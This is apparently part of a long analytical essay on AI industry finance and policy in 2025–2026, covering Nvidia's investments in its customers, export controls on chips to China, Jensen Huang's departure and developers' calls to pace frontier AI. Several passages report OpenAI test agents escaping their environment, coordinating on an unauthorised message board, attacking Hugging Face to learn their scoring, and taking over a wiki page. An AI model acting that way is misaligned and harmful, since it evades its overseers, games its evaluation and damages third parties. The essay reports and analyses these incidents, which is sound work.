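| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $220 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $200 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | – | –$2.1 billion |

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion, and Meta had never reported negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012. The big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after these results.

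Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defended the spending by pointing to customers who were already paying, and did not mention AGI. Sales at Amazon's cloud business had risen 39% in a year. But some of those customers are AI developers. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, argues in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) that the growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows people will pay for AI, and that both are customers of the cloud companies. She meant this as reassurance, but it also means that Amazon would lose business if investors stopped believing the developers' promises, and Nvidia would soon be affected too.

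Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and until recently its chief executive, made the best-known forecast of AI infrastructure spending. In August 2025 he described a $3 trillion to $4 trillion opportunity over the following five years. Fortune (2025) reported that by November the company's executives were using the same figures for annual industry spending by the end of the decade. Many people quote "$3–4 trillion by 2030" without saying whether they mean the five-year total or the annual figure.

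The five-year total now looks too low. In NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026), analysts at the Indian bank ICICI project that the four companies in the table, plus Oracle, will spend $5.4 trillion between 2026 and 2030, though not all of it on AI. The annual figure is much harder to reach. ICICI expects the five to spend $1.2 trillion in 2030, less than half of Huang's lower figure of $3 trillion. The research firm TrendForce is more optimistic, expecting nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Spending would then have to grow by 26% a year to reach $3 trillion in 2030. That's slower than in any recent year, but ICICI thinks spending will level off after 2027, when it exceeds the cash the companies generate.

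### Investing in its own customers

Nvidia has used its profits to buy shares in companies that buy its chips. It held $99 billion of shares in July 2026, up from $7 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares*. About half were in private companies. By the end of October the private holdings alone were worth $65.5 billion (Infobae, *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones*, 2026), because Nvidia had bought more and the companies' valuations had risen.

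In the largest deal, Nvidia pledged in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy as much as 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never finalised the pledge. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy up to a gigawatt of computing capacity. Nvidia (2025) presented both agreements as sales news in the highlights of its quarterly results.

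If Nvidia pays a developer one dollar for new shares and the developer spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia gets its dollar back and reports a dollar of revenue. The chips cost about 25 cents to make, so Nvidia reports about 75 cents of gross profit and has in effect paid about 25 cents for shares priced at a dollar. If the shares are worth a dollar, the 75 cents is a real profit. If the developer fails, Nvidia loses the 25 cents it spent making the chips.

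In practice, developers combine Nvidia's investment with money from other sources. The research firm NewStreet estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 billion on Nvidia chips for every $10 billion Nvidia invested, and said this was effectively a discount (Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia is Backstopping America’s AI Boom*). At a 75% margin, those chips cost $8.75 billion to make. If OpenAI's shares became worthless, Nvidia would have sold $35 billion of chips for $25 billion, a 29% discount, and would still have made $16.25 billion. Nvidia therefore has little to lose on such a deal, as long as it receives the other $25 billion.

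Critics say that Nvidia is funding demand for its own chips. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, calls Nvidia's share purchases overreaching. In the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their equipment, reported the sales as growth, and lost heavily when the customers went bankrupt. FXStreet (2026) points out that five direct customers owed 70% of the $63 billion Nvidia was owed in July. That quarter, Nvidia's operations generated $24.1 billion in cash, about 40% of its $59.7 billion net profit, mainly because customers owed it $22.3 billion more than three months earlier.

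Rising share prices can also make the loop look more profitable than it is. In the first half of the financial year, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit. Those gains depend on what the next investor will pay for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so Nvidia's reported profit partly reflects investors' belief in the developers' promises. Nvidia excludes these gains from the adjusted profit figures that most analysts use.

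By August, Nvidia had invested or committed nearly $50 billion in AI developers, a small part of its expected free cash flow. Colette Kress, its finance chief, told investors that month that some people would call this circular financing, but "we see it differently." She said the developers would become the largest technology companies in history and that only a lack of chips was holding them back (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Brushes Off ‘Circular Financing’ Fears After Massive Sales Beat*). She also expected them to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business the next year (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

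Those figures give a range for the size of the problem. The revenue forecast Kress gave that day implied sales of about $700 billion, so the quarter expected to come from the developers is $175 billion. If the developers spent all of Nvidia's $50 billion on its chips in one year, that money would cover 29% of their purchases and 7% of Nvidia's sales. At NewStreet's ratio, $50 billion of investment goes with all $175 billion of the developers' expected purchases. The smaller estimate is right if other investors would have funded the developers anyway, and the larger one if they invested because Nvidia did. NewStreet's ratio also came from a single deal that never went through, so the truth is probably in between.

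The chips are also scarce, which helps Nvidia's case. Huang said in August that demand was well above what his suppliers could provide. A company that can sell every chip it gets doesn't need to pay people to buy them, but it may have another reason to do so. A source who has worked on AI infrastructure told Fortune that Nvidia fears becoming a supplier of interchangeable parts, and Huang thought it dangerous to rely on a few giant buyers, several of which design their own AI chips. So for now Nvidia's money may affect who gets the chips more than how many it sells. If the shortage ends, it will be much clearer how much of the demand depended on Nvidia's money.

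Nvidia's guarantees could cost it more than the shares. It had $118 billion of them outstanding in October, most of it for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. It also promises smaller cloud companies a minimum income from their data centres, which satisfies their banks, and takes a share of any rent above that. "We get paid twice," Kress said. In a slump, Nvidia would lose chip sales and also have to cover the bills it had guaranteed for the same customers. For some projects financed by insurers and pension funds, Huang offered to support up to 25% of the equipment's resale value (Fortune (2026)).

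Investors took the risk seriously when they heard in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI. The yearly price of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt rose from $40,000 to $82,000, and the company's shares lost $250 billion in value. Bill Birmingham of the fund manager Rex Financial thought shareholders saw the news as a sign of weak demand, as critics of circular financing would expect.

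### National AI and the AGI remark

Huang also sells to governments. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he said that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence, because a nation's data contains its culture and history. Nvidia calls this pitch "sovereign AI". It appeals to a worry most ministers already have about depending on foreigners, and it doesn't require a forecast of AGI or a Chinese threat.

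Nvidia has sold many chips for national AI projects. In August 2025 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected these projects to bring in more than $20 billion that financial year, roughly 9% of the company's eventual revenue for the year. A year later, Nvidia's results listed national AI infrastructure that it was building with Japan's government and companies, gigawatt-scale projects in South Korea, and 35 supercomputers in development across Europe.

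The governments had their own reasons to buy, including science, defence and models that work well in their languages, so nobody can say how many of these sales Huang's speeches produced. The argument is also incomplete, because a country that builds a national AI system with Nvidia chips replaces some of its dependence on American software with dependence on American hardware. The US government decides who may buy that hardware, and the chips need replacing after several years.

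In 2024 Huang said that AI could pass any human test within five years, and that whether this counted as AGI depended on the definition. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a different test for AGI, asking when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied that it could now, and added, "I think we've achieved AGI."

Huang was imagining a small company, in which an AI agent makes an app that billions of people briefly pay a little money for, and he noted that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. He said the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero. On Huang's reading, a system could pass the test with one lucky success, even if it couldn't do most intellectual work as well as people. Many headlines quoted his sentence about AGI but left out the app. In September, Huang said that AGI had arrived with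 GPT-6 Astra, but he didn't define AGI.

A chip seller who says AGI is here is telling businesses that AI is worth buying now. Unlike a developer, Huang wasn't asking anyone to fund the search for AGI. In the August results he said that AI was "doing useful work" and that computing power had become revenue, and he told analysts that an AI agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user. All of this could be true of models that nobody would call AGI. He also attacked other executives' warnings about AI's dangers. If governments had acted on those warnings, construction would have slowed.

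### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned through problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model at the time. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion of market value that day, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history.

In its paper on V3, the earlier model on which R1 was based, DeepSeek reported using about $5.6 million worth of chip time for the final training run, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. DeepSeek said in the paper that this figure left out earlier experiments, staff and the price of the chips themselves. Investors had noticed the figure because American developers were spending far more. If a small company could train a good model so cheaply, the argument went, the world would need far fewer chips.

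Technology executives soon argued that cheap models would increase spending. Satya Nadella of Microsoft cited the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Altman said computing power mattered more than ever. Huang later said DeepSeek had increased the need for computing by "maybe 100 to 1000 times", because reasoning models use much more computing power for each answer (Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*).

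The paradox doesn't always hold. If each task needs a tenth of the computing, total demand for chips rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks, which they have so far. Nvidia was worth over $4 trillion by July 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο CEO της Nvidia πούλησε μετοχές άνω των $50 εκατ*, and its quarterly revenue is now almost three times what it was just before the fall. The executives were right that demand would rise, though they had a strong interest in that outcome.

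In Washington, politicians used the news to argue for less regulation. Donald Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI. He argued that the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. OpenAI cited DeepSeek in its March request to the White House as evidence that the American lead was narrowing.

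This argument was weak. Biden's order had mainly required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and nobody showed that it had slowed them down. DeepSeek's savings came from engineering, some of it forced on the company by a shortage of good chips. If anything, R1 is evidence that a company can do well despite regulation, because DeepSeek worked under stricter chatbot rules than its American competitors. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and follow censorship rules.

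Some said that R1 proved export controls had failed, but Dario Amodei said that it made them more important.

### Whether to sell chips to China

Amodei argued for withholding chips from China in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the trend, because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Companies spend the savings on training better models, he argued, so the leaders still need more chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive around 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought both countries would have such AI if China could get that many chips, but that otherwise the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead.

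Huang argued that the United States would win by selling chips to China, because he wanted the world's AI, including China's, to run on American technology. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% since the start of Biden's presidency, and that export controls had given Chinese chip makers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to catch up. He estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2026 and said that losing it would reduce American jobs and tax revenue. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then issued a softer statement saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America should win over developers everywhere.

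The two executives therefore used the race claim to argue for opposite policies, each favoring the one that suited his company. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and with everyone else who wants scarce chips, while Nvidia wants more customers. However, Amodei took some commercial risk in January 2026 when he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic.

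Much of the disagreement depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it is two years away, Chinese chip makers have too little time to build good substitutes for Nvidia's chips, and withholding those chips could decide who builds powerful AI first. If it is fifteen years away, they have time, and export controls may mainly protect Huawei from competition with Nvidia. The claim that powerful AI is imminent therefore supports Amodei's policy more than Huang's. Huang has said that AGI already exists, which would weaken the case for his own policy if he meant what Amodei means by powerful AI.

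The Biden administration first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that it could still sell there. Later debate was about the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20 but two generations behind Nvidia's best chip.

| Date | What changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
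| July 2025 | Washington promised licences for the H20 | Nvidia prepared to resume sales |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agreed to give Washington 15% of its H20 revenue from China | Beijing discouraged purchases, and large orders never came |
| December 2025 | Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers | The Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026 |
| August 2026 | China let in the first H200s, case by case | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter |
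| November 2026 | Washington restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China |

The January rule limited Nvidia's exports to China to half of what it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and the exports couldn't reduce the supply available to those customers. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

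The evidence that Nvidia influenced policy is stronger than the evidence for most of OpenAI's requests. Huang had lobbied for months, he was close to Trump, and the policy moved from refusing the sales to permitting them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the rule by saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Huang's argument. Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Trump announced the change after meeting Xi Jinping, and he may have been trading chips for something else. The tariff on the sales also gave him a reason to allow them.

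Beijing then did much of what Amodei had wanted Washington to do by restricting imports of the H200, to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Kress had already told investors that large Chinese orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition there (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. By November, several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would buy 100,000 chips or fewer at around the usual H200 price.

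Neither side got what it had argued for. The $2.4 billion was 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, and if the tariff applied to all of it, Washington collected about $600 million. Chinese chip makers got a home market with little American competition. James (2026) concluded in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Nvidia had come back too late. Huang could blame the controls for driving Beijing to this, while Amodei could argue that Beijing had always wanted independence. China announced that aim long before 2022, but the controls made it much more urgent.

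Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips in other countries. The rules of 16 November bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated the rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If that's right, Chinese demand through foreign data centres was worth about five times as much as the licensed sales Huang had spent a year lobbying for.

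Kress said that the new rules wouldn't reduce revenue because so many other customers were waiting for the chips. This undercuts Huang's point about jobs and taxes, because when Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip that China can't buy goes to someone else. His stronger argument was that Chinese developers who learn to work without Nvidia may never come back.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed H200s and related chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its August forecast and then made $2.4 billion of them, so a forecast without them doesn't show that the halt is permanent.

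### Huang's resignation

By then Huang had left Nvidia, which announced on 12 November 2026 that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect (Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*). He had run the company since co-founding it in 1993. Kress became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a board member who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first chair.

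Huang's departure followed newspaper reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, and had nothing to do with forecasts or sales. American authorities suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence and Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. Huang apologised to his staff for being unfaithful to his wife and denied compromising national security. The board said it had no reason to think he had, and hired a law firm to investigate. China called the spying claims unsubstantiated, and Eastern Eye's *The end of an era at Nvidia* notes that nobody has established them as fact. On 11 November the New York Times reported a second affair, with an executive who worked under him.

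Accounts differ on whether Jensen Huang stepped down voluntarily. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the board accepted his voluntary resignation after the disclosure of personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct. A person familiar with the matter said the directors had met the day before to consider removing him (Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026)). Bloomberg reported that he was ousted (carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Huang has since said he would return if asked (Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*), but Jones has said the board doesn't intend to reinstate him.

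The new export rules came four days after he resigned. Such rules usually take longer than that to write, so officials had probably started while he was still in charge, though they may have found it easier to issue the rules once Trump's friend had gone. Three Republican-led House committees asked Huang to testify, and two Democratic senators demanded that the Commerce Department preserve its records on Nvidia's dealings with China. Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls, and Jones said the next chief executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully".

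Nvidia's investments in its customers may change sooner than its sales. In August Huang said that his only regret about the frontier developers was not investing "more and sooner" (Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026)). In November Kress said that Nvidia would still support strong customers but would examine new investments and guarantees rigorously as the market matured. Nvidia had joined 105 funding rounds so far that year, often as the largest investor, and venture capitalists expected smaller cheques. Umesh Padval of Seligman Ventures said that everyone had felt safe when Nvidia held shares in a company. Other investors hoped that Google, Amazon, Microsoft or the rival chip maker AMD would fill the gap. Dharmesh Thakker of Battery Ventures doubted that any of them would fund, as Nvidia had, companies with no revenue.

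## The developers' calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026 the leading developers, whose chip purchases Nvidia depends on, began asking for ways to slow down. That is hard to explain if they talk about powerful AI only to raise money. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they started asking, and a company that warns investors its product may soon be too powerful to control is also telling them that the product is powerful.

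### The June statements and the July letter

On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models. Anthropic expected to use that option if the other leading developers, in several countries, verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark were writing about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and train its own successor. They said this hadn't happened and might never happen, but that Anthropic's model, Claude, was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

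Four days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. They also wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This was more cautious than the company's earlier goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that in October 2025 OpenAI had been aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by the same date. Daily Sabah nevertheless reported the statement as a prediction that self-improving AI would arrive by then. OpenAI was less cautious again by early September, when, according to Fortune (2026), it said it was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028 and that its research staff were already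 using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of their own.

Anthropic confidentially filed for an IPO a few days before its June statement. Semafor covered OpenAI's filing and OpenAI's call for a possible slowdown in the same short item. Some reports made the calls sound stronger than they were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that the company was urging an industry-wide pause, but Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause and promised to research how it might work.

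A company gives up very little by promising to stop if everyone else does. If stopping would cost it $10 billion and there is a 1% chance that all its rivals agree, the expected cost of the promise is $100 million. Favaro and Clark conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but argued that this would mostly change which lab was in the lead. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. He put the chance of any slowdown at zero, partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one.

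On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI were among those who signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter and stressed that its signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but were not asking anyone to slow down yet. That probably helps explain how people from competing companies could all sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

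The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the agents.

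### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that he heard executives express more fear in private than to the press.

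Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to want what their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both men said today's models couldn't cause extinction. Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew. He thought people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

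Four days after the resignation, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) than his company had in June. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also thought that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

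His plan had three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
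- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He said that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

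Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. He told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*). The next day he said he was highly confident that SpaceX would launch AI servers with Nvidia chips into space in 2027 (International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%*).

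### The market on 14 September

Stock markets opened on Monday 14 September with investors wondering whether AI companies would buy fewer chips. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026), gives the falls by the end of the day:

| Company | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | 3.4% |
| AMD | AI chips | 4.4% |
| Broadcom | Chips, including custom AI chips | 4.8% |
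| Micron | Memory chips | 5.3% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | 7.3% |
| Soitec | Materials for chips | 12.6% |

Nvidia lost $176.6 billion in market value. SoftBank shares fell as much as 13.2% during trading in Tokyo (The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*). The Nasdaq index fell only 0.6%.

By late morning in New York, shares in some of the companies that buy the chips had risen, with Alphabet up almost 2% and Microsoft and Meta up about 1.5%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said in Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and keep earning money from the ones they had. Nvidia, which sells the chips, would not have that advantage. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no lab had announced that it would stop training.

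Investors had other bad news besides the essay. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Nvidia's shares had also lost about 5% in the four trading days before the essay could affect them, though Coxon resigned on the first of those days. So it would be wrong to attribute the whole $176.6 billion to Amodei, but the difference between chip sellers and chip buyers still looks like a response to talk of a slowdown, because higher oil prices and interest rates wouldn't obviously hurt Nvidia and help Meta.

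The fall in share prices, often cited as evidence that the warnings were sincere, is weaker evidence than it sounds because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded. The losses fell on their suppliers, and a developer that buys chips would benefit from lower chip prices. The fall in SoftBank's share price is more relevant because SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, but Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's IPO could explain it by itself.

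### The reply from Trump and Huang

When reporters asked Trump about the essay, he said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday he wrote on Truth Social that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

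On the same Monday, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told the audience, adding that AI's critics were playing into the hands of people, possibly including China, Financial Express reports.

Altman and OpenAI had been making Trump's argument for years. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China was determined to overtake the United States, and argued that developers should therefore be freed from state laws. Johnson was now using the same claim to reject rules that Altman wanted. In an earlier paper on competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic had also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Trump had made AI dominance national policy in his first week back in office, so his position can't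 simply be attributed to the developers. But they had put a lot of effort into telling Washington that it must not wait.

Amodei hadn't abandoned the race claim either. He wrote in his essay that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, and that the United States could keep its lead through a coordinated slowdown. Whether he's right about the lead depends on how large it is and how long the slowdown lasts. Estimates published that autumn put Chinese open-weight models between three and seven months behind the best American models on sale. If American companies took an extra year to reach some level of capability while Chinese companies kept up their present speed, the Chinese would get there between five and nine months earlier. Trump's objection is a good one against that kind of slowdown. It is much weaker if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because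 then they would slow down too, and it doesn't apply to a slowdown that China joins. Amodei told CBS that the biggest practical obstacle was not knowing whether China would join.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained on the same Monday about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026)). Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Officials in Beijing may have been more pleased in private, but in public they and Trump each described the plan as favoring the other country.

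Huang's response hardened over the following week. On the day of the phone call, he praised Coxon's courage and said the panic was forcing a false choice between fast innovation and safety. Six days later, he told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said the warnings made no sense coming from the people building AI, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he didn't know what those reasons were. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) also quotes him claiming that the developers wanted relief from existing laws.

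The argument about motives is incomplete, because a person who says something that makes no sense may just be wrong. Huang also had an ulterior motive, since a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. But he was partly right about the laws. Amodei was asking for new rules on evaluators, but he also wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could talk about safety.

### Are the warnings marketing?

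Critics attribute the developers' calls to self-interest. Gary Marcus told reporters in June that talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public that was turning against AI. David Sacks, by then a former White House AI czar, said Anthropic was spreading fear to get rules that would sideline its competitors. In September he added that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they feared product-liability lawsuits if their models helped someone carry out a damaging cyberattack (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

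Altman postponed OpenAI's IPO and gave safety as the reason. This is only weak evidence against Marcus's claim that the warnings were meant to help sell shares, because OpenAI had said in June that it hadn't decided on a date, and a company losing billions of dollars may have other reasons to wait. Anthropic went on preparing its own IPO. The timing of the June statements looks bad, but these companies are nearly always raising money, so nearly any warning they issue will come around the time of a fundraising. OpenAI had asked for an international AI authority as early as 2023, and Amodei was writing about AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

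OpenAI's handling of its own accidents is better evidence of whether its warnings are marketing. According to Fortune, evidence emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose this. A company that used danger as advertising would want people to hear about such an incident, so OpenAI seems to have found its agents' behaviour embarrassing.

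Whether the proposals would shut out competitors depends on how the rules are written. If a rule halved everyone's speed, a rival three months behind Anthropic would need six months to reach Anthropic's current level, and Anthropic's lead would double. If a rule instead held every company at a certain level of capability until evaluators were satisfied, the leader would have to wait and the rival could catch up. The Wall Street analyst Dan Ives told investors that Meta and others would use a slowdown to close the gap. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He could want that to protect Anthropic's lead, or because he is frightened and knows that his investors and rivals have to agree, so his preference for coordination doesn't show which motive he has.

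Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he argues that Anthropic shouldn't set the pace, even if Amodei's worry is genuine, because the company is winning the race and preparing an IPO. This seems the strongest of the criticisms because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

Sacks's point about lawsuits somewhat undermines his other complaints, because a company has reason to fear paying for a damaging cyberattack only if its models might help cause one. That danger would exist even if the company's motive were selfish.

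Coxon is the hardest person to fit into the marketing theory. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios, "I left before any of my equity vested." So he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, whereas many of the roughly 1,100 people who signed the July letter presumably own shares in their employers. He also said that his former bosses sounded more worried in private than in public, but people using fear as marketing would tend to sound more worried in public.

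Coxon's evidence is about what people at Anthropic believe. Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, so their worry isn't surprising, and they could all be mistaken. The incidents are firmer evidence for outsiders. METR's investigation established that OpenAI's agents worked together, broke out and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. This is good support for Amodei's demand for outside scrutiny, but weaker support for his forecast about the whole internet, which he expressed as a worry about what agents "could be capable of". It is too early to judge that forecast, because his 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027.

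### What came of the calls

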